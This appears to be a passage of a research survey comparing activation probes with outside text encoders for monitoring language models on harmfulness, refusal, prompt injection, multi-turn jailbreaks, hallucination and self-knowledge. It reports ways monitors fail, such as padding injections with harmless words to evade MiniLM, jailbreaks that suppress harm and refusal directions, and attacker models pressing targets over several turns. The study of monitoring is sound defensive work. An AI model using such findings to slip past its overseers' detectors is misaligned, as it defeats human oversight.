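The text is identical in the last two rows, so an outside encoder gives both the same score.

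### Judging and refusing

Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses, and researchers often used that direction to detect harmfulness as well. But a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so ordinary data can't show whether a direction that separates the two groups represents harm, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a second direction, for harmfulness, and tested both by pushing models' activations along each.

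Pushing models along the harmfulness direction could lead them to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the instruction. One test asks the model whether an instruction is harmful and tells it to answer "Certainly" or "No". "Certainly" ordinarily goes with complying and "No" with refusing, but in this test "Certainly" means that the instruction is harmful. A harmfulness direction should therefore push the answer towards "Certainly", and a refusal direction should push it towards "No". The forced choice matters because, according to an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model that is free to answer in its own words may respond to the refusal direction by declining to answer at all.

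A model may therefore represent an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. Models also accept instructions they represent as harmful. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal representations of harm barely changed. A detector that reads these representations performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to screen prompts, across several kinds of jailbreak.

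If the target's judgement of harm usually follows the text and survives fine-tuning, an outside encoder that captures the text's meaning well should often match that judgement. Training the target to comply would then mostly change its refusals, which an encoder's score did not predict well even before that training.

*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts its reply. A good encoder might still flag a jailbroken request as harmful, which is useful in a filter, but its score would not show whether the jailbreak had changed the target's judgement. The paper also proposes fine-tuning models to link the two directions more tightly, so the relationship between judging harm and refusing can also differ from one target to the next.

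### What embedding models separated in 2024

It makes sense to test whether an encoder can tell a harmful request from a harmful topic before testing whether it follows the target's judgement. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim and colleagues tested eleven embedding models on 250 pairs of prompts, each with an unsafe prompt and a similar safe one. Most pairs came from XSTest, and the researchers wrote 50 of the unsafe prompts themselves. An encoder that captures the difference in safety should give the two prompts in a pair fairly different vectors.

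Raw cosines are not comparable between encoders. Two random prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 in one model and 0.72 in another. The researchers therefore rescaled each cosine:

normalised similarity = (cosine − average for random pairs) / (1 − average for random pairs)

On a scale where 0 is the similarity of two random prompts and 1 means that the vectors point the same way, a cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.78 in the first model and 0.28 in the second.

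The encoders were best at separating prompts that used the same word in different senses. Pairs with figurative language averaged a similarity of 0.36, and pairs with homonyms averaged 0.42. The encoders did much worse when the words kept their meaning and the context made the request safe, as with a question about stealing a car and the same question about the video game GTA 4. Pairs of this type averaged 0.59. History pairs had the highest average, 0.64. In one, the first prompt asks why Hitler attacked Poland and the second asks why he was right to. In both of these types, the two prompts share a topic and differ only in the request.

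Larger encoders tended to be better at separating harmful requests from similar harmless ones. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write five safe variants of each of 939 unsafe prompts, changing only a few words, and measured the similarity between each unsafe prompt and its nearest variant. Lower similarity means better separation. In one family of four models, average similarity fell from 0.68 for the smallest (110 million parameters) to 0.60 for the largest (4.9 billion). The best score, 0.57, came from LLM2vec-Mistral, an embedding model adapted from a language model. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.64. A version of LLM2vec built on Llama 3 scored 0.63, although it led a standard embedding benchmark among models trained on public data. A high rank on general benchmarks is therefore a poor predictor of how well an encoder makes this distinction.

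These figures are most relevant to filters that compare each prompt with a database of known unsafe ones, and less relevant to probes. Cosine similarity depends on every coordinate, so two prompts can have very similar vectors and still differ consistently along one direction that a probe could use.

### Small text classifiers against probes

Alpman and Altun trained classifiers on outside representations of the text and compared them with probes transferred from one language model to another. One classifier used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs, with more weight for rare words. The other used the vectors of MiniLM, a small multilingual embedding model. The table gives AUROCs.

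| Test | TF-IDF | MiniLM | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the training dataset | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Prompt injections translated into Turkish | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Injections inside documents of about 4,000 tokens | 0.84 | – | 0.72–0.76 |
| Prompt injections from a different dataset | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
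| XSTest, after training on JailbreakBench | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The text classifiers matched or outperformed the transferred probes in the first three rows. On the original injection dataset, with false alarms held to 1%, MiniLM caught 95% of injections, TF-IDF 92% and the transferred probe 85%. On the long documents, even probes trained on the target scored only 0.77, well below a word-counting method, and Alpman and Altun could not establish why.

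The order reverses in the other rows, where the wording changes or harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. On XSTest, TF-IDF does little better than guessing. Alpman and Altun also wrote 100 harmless prompts that contain typical trigger words, on subjects such as computer security, law and medicine. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, TF-IDF flagged 22% of these harmless prompts and MiniLM flagged 43%, while the transferred probe flagged none. With thresholds set for 1%, TF-IDF flagged only 1%, but MiniLM still flagged 19%. The prompts are synthetic and there are only 100 of them, but the gap is large.

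MiniLM was also easy to evade. When Alpman and Altun added 100 harmless words to each injection, the share that MiniLM caught fell by 84 percentage points, compared with 3 points for the transferred probe. Averaging may be part of the reason, because in an encoder that averages its token vectors, a 20-word injection followed by 100 harmless words makes up about a sixth of the average.

MiniLM poorly represents current embedding models, many of which are built from language models with billions of parameters. The language models in this comparison had 4 to 12 billion parameters. So the experiment changes both the classifier's access to the target and the capability of the network that processes the text.

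Alpman and Altun's other results help separate the two. On XSTest, probes trained on each of their six models' own activations reached AUROCs between 0.967 and 0.993. An overseer with no access to a closed target could run any of these open models as a surrogate and classify the prompts about as accurately as a transferred probe on the target would. For this label, the advantage over MiniLM seems to come from processing the text with a large language model, largely regardless of which one. An embedding model adapted from such a model might keep the advantage or lose part of it in contrastive training.

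### Stronger outside readers

Language models trained as classifiers show how much a capable model can detect from the text alone. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared how well four kinds of probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and two outside monitors detected harmful replies. The monitors received only the text of the conversation. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the same dataset as the probes, and the other was Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, an existing safety classifier. The table shows both monitors, the probe that did best on complete replies and the probe that did best during generation.

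| Monitor | AUROC, complete reply | Harmful replies caught during generation | Median point of first alarm | Safe replies with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.982 | 91% | 29% of the way through | 8% |
| Probe with a rolling window | 0.971 | 91% | 14% | 2% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 95% | 3% | 6% |

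On complete replies, both outside monitors beat every probe, and the gap is wider than it looks from the AUROCs. With thresholds meant to allow 1% false alarms, the fine-tuned model caught 93% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones, while the probe on averaged activations caught 90% and raised false alarms on 3.9%. During generation, Qwen3Guard caught the most harmful replies and caught them earliest, but the rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms. The probes' clearest advantage is that they need little extra compute, because they reuse activations the target produces anyway.

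Neither outside monitor is an embedding model, so the result shows what a strong surrogate can do with text, but not how much of that ability a single embedding vector would preserve. The result also concerns the harmfulness of a reply, which is a property of the text, so the whole exchange contains all the information an outside monitor needs to judge it.

Khatri and colleagues argue that outside guard models have no access to what happens inside the target. Their probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, a set of labelled conversations, compared with 76.8 to 81.9 for three guard models. On BeaverTails, the probe scored 82.7 and the outside models ranged from 71.8 to 89.9. The outside models' scores come from other papers, so the comparison is approximate. These results are a good argument for using probes, which take little compute. They don't show that the target's activations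 contain information about harm that the text lacks, because the labels describe the text.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A detector's score also depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. Easy negatives are harmless prompts from an unrelated source, and hard negatives are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, measured the difference in ten languages. Their easy test combined harmful requests from one dataset with ordinary instructions from another, and a classifier using only prompt length had an AUROC of 0.69. Their hard test used XSTest, where length alone gave 0.53, close to chance.

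They translated the prompts by machine into nine languages and ran them through two open models. For each test, they trained a probe on a model's activations for the English prompts and applied it to the other languages. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Language | Easy negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
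| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the hard test, the English probe is barely better than guessing in Amharic, although the easy test alone suggests that the model represents harm almost as well in Amharic as in English. The second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed the same pattern, with 0.547 for Amharic.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm gets worse in languages with less training data. To check whether poor translation could explain their results instead, they translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But this check could miss mistranslations in XSTest, where some safe prompts depend on English words with two meanings. A translation might make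 "killing" a computer process sound like killing a person, and translating it back could restore the English word. It's also possible that the model does represent harm in Amharic, but along a different direction than in English. The experiment can't rule that out because the probes learned only from English.

If the conclusion is right, Qwen can't distinguish a harmful Amharic request from a similar harmless one. An outside encoder with better Amharic could still label them correctly, so it would make a better filter than a probe on Qwen. But it would be a worse guide to how Qwen represents harm, because it would draw a distinction that Qwen doesn't.

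Detecting harm can be hard in English too. Balani and Panda describe work by Schwarz (2026), who wrote harmless prompts to match harmful ones in topic and form. In three model families, the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated sources to between 0.59 and 0.69 on the matched pairs. A probe on the target's own activations can therefore also detect a request's topic or form instead of its harmfulness. Alpman and Altun's probes scored 0.97 on XSTest without training on it, so Schwarz's pairs are probably a harder test.

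### Whose pain it is

Research on pain provides the sharpest contrast between detecting a concept in text and matching how language models represent it. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They studied how models represent pain and what the representation does, but left open whether any model feels it.

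They wrote 200 sentences, half about painful situations of five kinds, such as grief, humiliation and physical injury. The other half covered things easily confused with pain, including fear, anger and bodily sensations that don't hurt. They took the difference of means between the two halves and removed from it the main directions along which the non-painful sentences vary.

The researchers repeated the procedure with four static word embeddings to test whether word statistics alone could explain their findings. A static embedding gives each word the same vector in every context. They represented each sentence by the average of its words' vectors, then measured where 420 short conversations fell along each direction. In some conversations, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or tried to convince it that its memory was wrong, and in others the user was suffering. The scores in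 the lower three rows are in standard deviations.

| | 25 language models | Four static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, pain against other held-out sentences | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Harm to the model minus suffering of the user | +1.03 (average) | −0.44, +0.06, +0.16, +0.30 |
| Sentences about pain in the first person | +0.84 (average) | +0.68 to +0.73 |
| Sentences about pain in the third person | −0.07 (average) | +0.29 to +1.15 |

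The static embeddings detect pain with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 on held-out sentences, which would count as a success in many of the experiments described so far. But in all 25 language models, harm directed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering. The static embeddings show this difference weakly, hardly at all, or in reverse. They also mostly fail to lower the score when the pain is someone else's, although one of the four, fastText, does so to some extent.

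In a further test, Tagliabue and colleagues changed only the target of an insult, rewriting 60 conversations so that the user said "I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot". The original insults had raised the language models' scores on the pain direction above those for neutral conversations, and the change removed about half of that rise. Scores dropped in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. An average of word vectors hardly changes when "you" becomes "I", so it can't reproduce the drop.

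The experiment puts outside encoders at a large disadvantage because it uses static embeddings, which ignore word order and context. Tagliabue and colleagues didn't test a modern sentence encoder, which distinguishes "you" from "I" in context. All 25 models have the self/other pattern, including 11 that had no chat training, so another language model could probably stand in for the target here.

An embedding model may be a poor stand-in here because it processes the conversation without being about to reply. Tagliabue and colleagues read the language models' activations just before the model replies, when "you" refers to whoever speaks next. They acknowledge that their test can't tell whether the activations represent the model's own pain or the current speaker's. On either interpretation, the activations depend on who is about to speak, and there is little reason to expect an encoder that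 only has to match related texts to represent that in the same way.

The same applies to harmful requests. An encoder could separate texts about harm from other texts with an AUROC near 0.9 and still differ from the target model in how it arranges them by who harms whom.

### The same refusals with different activations

Pain scores differed between language models and word embeddings, but the language models largely agreed with each other. An outside encoder faces a more basic problem when two targets behave the same but differ internally. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs in *DANGERLENS* from three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older open model. They safety-trained one copy of each model on 1,000 examples. They trained the other copy to comply with 1,000 harmful requests, then gave it the same safety training. Afterwards the two copies were almost equally safe, and both complied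 with 0% to 0.4% of 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

To compare the copies' activations, the researchers used a method that translates an activation from the middle of the network into the words it most favours:

1. While the model writes its reply, take activations from the layers between 45% and 90% of the way up, at four points in the reply.
2. Convert each activation into scores for the whole vocabulary, using an estimate of how that layer affects the last one, and keep the 20 highest-scoring candidates.
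3. Have a separate language model, which doesn't know which copy produced them, count the candidates that name a harmful goal or a means to it relevant to the request.

In one case, the model refused a request while "phishing" was among the top candidates. After training on 200 harmful examples, it complied with the same request and used that word.

On average, the copies with earlier harmful training had more such candidates at all three sizes. The difference was small, peaking at about 0.1 of the 20 candidates in the model with 4 billion parameters. It also varied with the type of harm, and in the largest model it reversed for cyber abuse and for abuse aimed at people's identity. Each copy's activations came from its own reply, so wording could explain part of the difference.

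The copies also responded differently to further training. Yang and colleagues trained both on the same new harmful examples and measured how often each then complied. In each cell, the first figure is for the copy that went straight to safety training, and the second is for the copy with earlier harmful training.

| Model size | Before | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
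| 0.5 billion | 0.2% / 0.4% | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 0.2% / 0.0% | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 0.1% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with earlier harmful training complied 12 percentage points more often than the one without it, which is well beyond the variation between training runs. By 1,000 examples, the gap had almost disappeared. In the largest model, the gap at 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that earlier harmful training leaves a lasting trace is therefore good for the 4-billion-parameter model and suggestive for the other sizes.

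The constancy argument applies most directly here. An outside encoder can't detect any of this from the prompt, because neither the prompt nor the encoder's weights contain information about the target's training.

Fitting a separate probe to each target's recorded behaviour helps in other cases, but it doesn't help here either. At a compliance rate of 0.4%, 320 requests produce one or two harmful replies, and a copy that never complies produces none. The two copies would have almost identical labels, and so almost identical probes. An encoder that also reads the replies has slightly more information, since two refusals can be worded differently. To tell the copies apart by their wording, the overseer would first need examples of refusals from models with each kind of history, and a closed model's customers rarely know its history.

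## Intent, and what a model knows about its own answers

"Intent" can mean what a user is trying to do or what the target model is about to do. A user's intent shows partly in the text, so an outside encoder has the same evidence about it as the target. The target's plans, and its knowledge of whether it can answer a question, are states of the target itself. Research on both kinds has found that a detector can score well by picking up something much simpler than intent or knowledge.

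### Hostile intent across a conversation

A single message often leaves the user's intent unclear. Someone asks how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog, then whether a vet could tell what the dog had eaten, then how to find out when the neighbours are away. A worried owner might ask the first two questions, and the third is innocent by itself, but the three together look more suspicious than any one alone.

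Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested whether the shape of a conversation reveals hostile users. They generated 7,525 conversations in which one language model tried, over at most eight turns, to get another to produce something harmful. An encoder turned each message into a vector, so each conversation became a path through vector space. They measured features of each path, such as its total length and the distance between its ends, and trained simple classifiers to predict from these measurements whether the attack would succeed. They did this with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a modern embedding model, and again with TF-IDF word counts.

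The AUROC was 0.991 with either encoder. But attacks stopped once they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran for eight turns. Eight turns contain 16 messages with 15 steps between them, and three turns contain 6 messages with 5 steps. If all steps are about equally long, the path of a failed attack is three times as long as that of a three-turn success, regardless of the messages' content. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference because path length still reflected it.

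Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.67 for the embedding model and between 0.68 and 0.70 for word counts, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. To work out how much of the original score came from length, they assumed that length and shape are independent and normally distributed for each outcome. An AUROC then corresponds to a separation d between successful and failed attacks,

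AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the squares of the separations due to length and shape add up. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.70 gives d = 0.74. Since 0.74² is about 5% of 3.35², length accounts for the other 95%.

That share is approximate, because the two scores come from different conversations. The six-turn set has nearly all of the failed attacks but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successful ones, since most successful attacks ended sooner. The late successes may be harder to predict than the early ones. But some of them presumably ended on the sixth turn, so that turn may contain the harmful reply itself. Dropping it lowered the AUROC for word counts from 0.70 to 0.67.

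Every conversation is an attack, so the classifiers predict whether the target will comply, not whether the user has hostile intent. The paths include the target's replies, so part of the signal may come from the target gradually becoming more compliant. To tell hostile users from ordinary ones, a service would need ordinary conversations of the same length for comparison.

Ozmen and Majumdar consider the two encoders' similar scores consistent with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The evidence for that is thin, because the path features discard what the messages are about and the classifiers relied on different features depending on the encoder. Since the features discard this content, the tie between word counts and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters shows only that these summaries of a path don't bring out any extra information the embeddings may carry about intent.

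The paths give some early warning. The word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone. The guard model Llama Guard 4 was at chance (0.49) when given four turns. The comparison is a little unfair because Llama Guard wasn't trained to forecast how a conversation would end.

A more direct attempt to follow intent comes from Highflame, a company that sells AI security. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, built a detector that keeps a running memory of the conversation. A small encoder, fine-tuned on safety data, turns each new message into a vector e, and a recurrent network combines it with the memory h from the previous turn:

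hₜ = (1 − z) hₜ₋₁ + z h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate memory computed from the new message and the old memory. The network also computes z, the fraction of the old memory to replace. If z is 0.3, the network keeps 70% of the old memory. A classifier then classifies the conversation using both the memory and the newest message, so it can respond to slow drift as well as to a single blatant request.

On 210 hostile and 800 ordinary conversations, DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.84, and the best of nine other detectors scored 0.67. DeepContext caught 83% of the hostile conversations and falsely flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary ones. Large guard models didn't benefit from seeing more of the conversation. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.51 when it received the last five turns and 0.42 when it received the whole conversation.

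The detector in *PSYCHOPASS* could be relying on conversation length. The hostile conversations had a median of seven turns and the ordinary ones four, and Albrethsen and colleagues report no test with equal lengths. The two groups also come from different collections, such as red-teaming contests for the hostile conversations and function-calling exercises for the ordinary ones, so a detector could learn the style of the source. Earlier results with hard negatives show how much that can inflate a score. Some of the hostile test conversations come from the same collections as the training data, although the conversations themselves are different.

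But length can't explain the result on single prompts. On JailbreakBench, where the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in theme, DeepContext had an F1 score of 0.98 and the next best detector had 0.88. Highflame has not published its full training set, so outsiders can't rule out overlap with the benchmark. Still, an encoder fine-tuned for safety can probably detect much of a user's intent from the text. Neither study examined a target model's activations, so neither shows whether the target itself represents that a conversation has turned hostile.

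### Predicting a model's errors from the question

Whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on what that model has learned, which seems to make a better case for using its own activations. But questions also differ in ways that any reader can see. If a model answers nearly all questions about geography correctly and nearly none about minor athletes, a probe can predict its errors quite well just by recognising the subject.

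In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. One was trained on Llama's activations, and the other on vectors from a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that received only the question. ParaRel questions have short factual answers, and Explain questions have longer ones. In the second and fourth rows, the test questions come from subject areas that the training questions didn't cover.

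| Questions | Small encoder, AUROC | Llama's activations, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, an encoder a few hundred times smaller than the target gets most of the way to the target's own score. Much of the encoder's score comes from subject matter, since it drops to 0.58 on unfamiliar subjects. Faulty labels also raise the score. If a dataset lists only one of several correct answers to a question, it marks the others as errors, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

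Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's score from the activation score and count the rest as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This overstates that awareness, because a 22.7-million-parameter encoder misses a lot of the information in a question. A larger outside model might close part of the gap without access to Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues tested larger outside models. The target models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered up to 10,000 questions from each of five datasets, three factual (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers then ran each question through the target itself, the other two language models and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and recorded the activation at the last token from every fifth layer. They trained linear probes on each model's activations to predict whether the target's answer was correct.

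Every probe, including those on outside vectors, was trained on the target's record of right and wrong answers. This training adjusts the readout to the target, so the constancy argument doesn't apply and the outside encoder has its best chance.

On the full test sets, peers and the embedding model both matched the target's own activations for mathematics. For facts, the target's activations had a small advantage over the embedding model, but Gemma was the only one of the three targets whose activations had an advantage over the best peer. Gemma's activations were also the best outside source in most of the factual comparisons, so they may represent questions better in general.

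Much of the signal comes from the nouns and names in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues ran only those words through the target model, probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. They fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, where mentioning something like a savings account doesn't make a problem harder or easier.

### Questions that divide the models

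The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on an outside model could score well by detecting whether that outside model knew the answer. For example, suppose two models answer 100 questions. They get the same 45 right and the same 35 wrong, and each gets 10 right that the other misses. The second model's results alone would predict the first model's with an AUROC of 0.80.

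This is why Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes again on disagreement subsets. In the example, the subset is the 20 questions that only one model got right, so using the second model's results to predict the first model's would give the wrong answer every time. The table, from a larger run that added Qwen3-32B, gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best probe on another language model, averaged over layers.

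| Target | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

All eight differences on the disagreement subsets were positive and statistically significant. The advantage was less consistent on Mintaka and absent on MATH, where the differences ranged from −0.011 to −0.004.

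The differences are small, and so are the scores behind them. Ashuach and colleagues also give each difference as a share of the distance between the outside probe and a perfect score:

share = (own − outside) / (1 − outside)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%, so 1 minus the outside probe's AUROC is 0.034/0.068, or 0.50. The outside probe therefore performed at chance, and Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53. The same calculation for the other targets and for HotpotQA gives roughly 0.46 to 0.56 for the outside probes and 0.49 to 0.57 for the models' own probes. The difference is clearer at the best single layer, where Gemma's own probe scores about 0.56 on TriviaQA and the outside one 0.48. Even so, a monitor that relied on this signal would be wrong nearly half the time on the questions where models differ.

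Another reason for caution is that the gap overstates how much the target's activations add. An outside probe has learned to use its own model's sense of knowing the answer, because that usually helped. On a disagreement subset this information is misleading every time, as in the example with 100 questions, and it lowers the outside score. Part of the gap therefore comes from the outside model's private state hurting the probe's predictions. This could not happen unless models had private states, so the conclusion that they do still holds for facts.

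An embedding model would not have this handicap, because it doesn't answer questions. It also has no disagreement subset, because Ashuach and colleagues define each subset by the answers of the two models they compare. Their disagreement test therefore doesn't cover Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The experiment establishes near-parity for an outside encoder on ordinary questions, but doesn't test one on the more informative questions where models disagree.

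One can say in advance what a fixed score would do there. Take the questions that exactly one of two targets gets right, and give each question a single score from the encoder. The first target's correct answers are the second target's errors, so ranking the first target's cases well means ranking the second's badly:

AUROC for the first target + AUROC for the second target = 1

A score fitted to neither target must average exactly 0.5 over the two, however good the encoder is. A separate probe for each target could do better. If one model is strong on geography and the other on sport, the encoder only has to recognise the subject, and each probe can learn from its labels how well its target does on that subject. This experiment would take little compute, because it needs only the embedding model's vectors for questions that the other models have already answered.

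In the early layers, the target's own probe has no factual advantage over the outside probes. The advantage appears between 25% and 40% of the way through the model and grows towards the output. This fits the idea that early layers encode the question in much the same way in every model, while later layers hold the result of looking up the fact.

For mathematics, the target had no consistent lead at any layer. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any reader can see. Another possible reason is that their probes use the end of the question, before the target has written a solution of up to 2,048 tokens. A slip in the tenth line may not have a cause that early. The GSM1K subsets are also small, with 142 to 216 questions.

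### Finding the error in a finished answer

An overseer often has the target's answer as well as the question. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, asked whether one model could detect where another starts to hallucinate. They ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained classifiers on the second model's activations to label each token as sound, the start of a hallucination, or the continuation of one.

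In the main test, the observer model was SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and it processed answers generated by Mistral-7B. Because the observer is the smaller model, its size can't explain a good result. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.005, because only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination.

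| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with label rules | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with label rules | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The "label rules" make the classifier learn which labels can follow which, so that it doesn't mark text as continuing a hallucination that never started. The observer did better with all three of these classifiers and worse with the two simpler ones. With 57 positive cases and a single training run, none of these gaps means much alone, so it is safest to conclude only that the outside model did about as well as the generator. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.471 when reading SmolLM2's answers, compared with 0.362 for SmolLM2's own activations, but Gupta and Buscaldi consider all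 their other observers more capable than SmolLM2.

This doesn't contradict Ashuach and colleagues, because the two experiments test different things. Before the answer is written, a reader has to predict whether the target will recall a fact. Afterwards, the reader only has to recognise a false or unsupported statement, which is a property of the text. A different model may even have an advantage at that point, since the generator has just assigned those words a high probability.

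The classifiers used activations at each token from SmolLM2, a language model. An embedding model that returns one vector for a whole answer couldn't show where the error starts. Running it on one sentence at a time might show which sentence contains the error, if the model represents facts well enough to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

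The same question arises when a model explains itself in words. If the target has access to its own state that no observer has, it should predict or explain its own behaviour better than an equally well-informed outsider can. Two large studies from 2026 reach different conclusions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found an advantage. They asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements about descriptions of people, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Five other models then predicted what the first would say about a similar person who differed in one or two features. They made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

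gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 87% with it, the gain is 0.07/0.20, or 35% of the possible improvement. Mayne and colleagues tested for self-knowledge by replacing the explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model | Gain, own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation |
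|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than one written by an outsider who saw only the question and the answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The outsider's explanation was 88% to 95% as good. Some of the difference may come from reasoning the model wrote out before answering. The Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning first, had the smallest advantage.

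The advantage might not require a model to inspect its own state. If a model tends to treat age as important, that tendency can shape both its diagnoses and its account of what matters in a diagnosis. The explanation would then help to predict the diagnoses because both come from the same weights. An overseer would still learn more from the model's own explanation than from another model's, since a different model has different tendencies.

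Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no advantage. They looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters a and b. Each such experiment yields a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the parameters would change the answer".

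One study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. If a model could draw on its own state, it should have learned to predict itself better than the other model learned to predict it. For both models, the other model did just as well. Models trained on claims about themselves also didn't clearly beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and saw only the transcript. Versions of Qwen with 8 and 397 billion parameters came within 0.03 AUROC of it.

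Karvonen and colleagues also gave outside predictors three tools for reading the target's activations: a sparse autoencoder and two language models trained to describe activations in words. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone, across two targets and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. A judge model checked the descriptions from one of the language models and, for only 0.6% of the true claims, found a statement that the feature caused the behaviour. An overseer relying on such tools would have learned a lot about what the target was representing but little about why it acted as it did.

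The two studies may both be right, because they differ in many respects. One measures the value of explanations for structured yes-or-no cases, and the other measures predictions about odd behaviour that turned up in real conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviours with a cause in the prompt, which an outsider can hope to find. The estimates aren't far apart either. In these tests, a model's knowledge of itself beyond what others can infer added a few percentage points at most.

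### Plans that have not reached the page

A plan is a state of the target that can eventually be checked against what the target does. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this to compare a target's activations with an outside encoder on the same text. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. A language model then divided the stories into 23,355 events and marked whether each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world.

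At the end of each event, two sets of probes predicted the type of a later event. One set used the writing model's activations, and the other used Gemini Embedding 2 on the story so far. The table gives average precision for the next event, averaged over the three types. The encoder's column shows the better of two ways of embedding the story.

| Model writing the story | Guessing from base rates | Gemini Embedding 2 | Own activations |
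|---|---|---|---|
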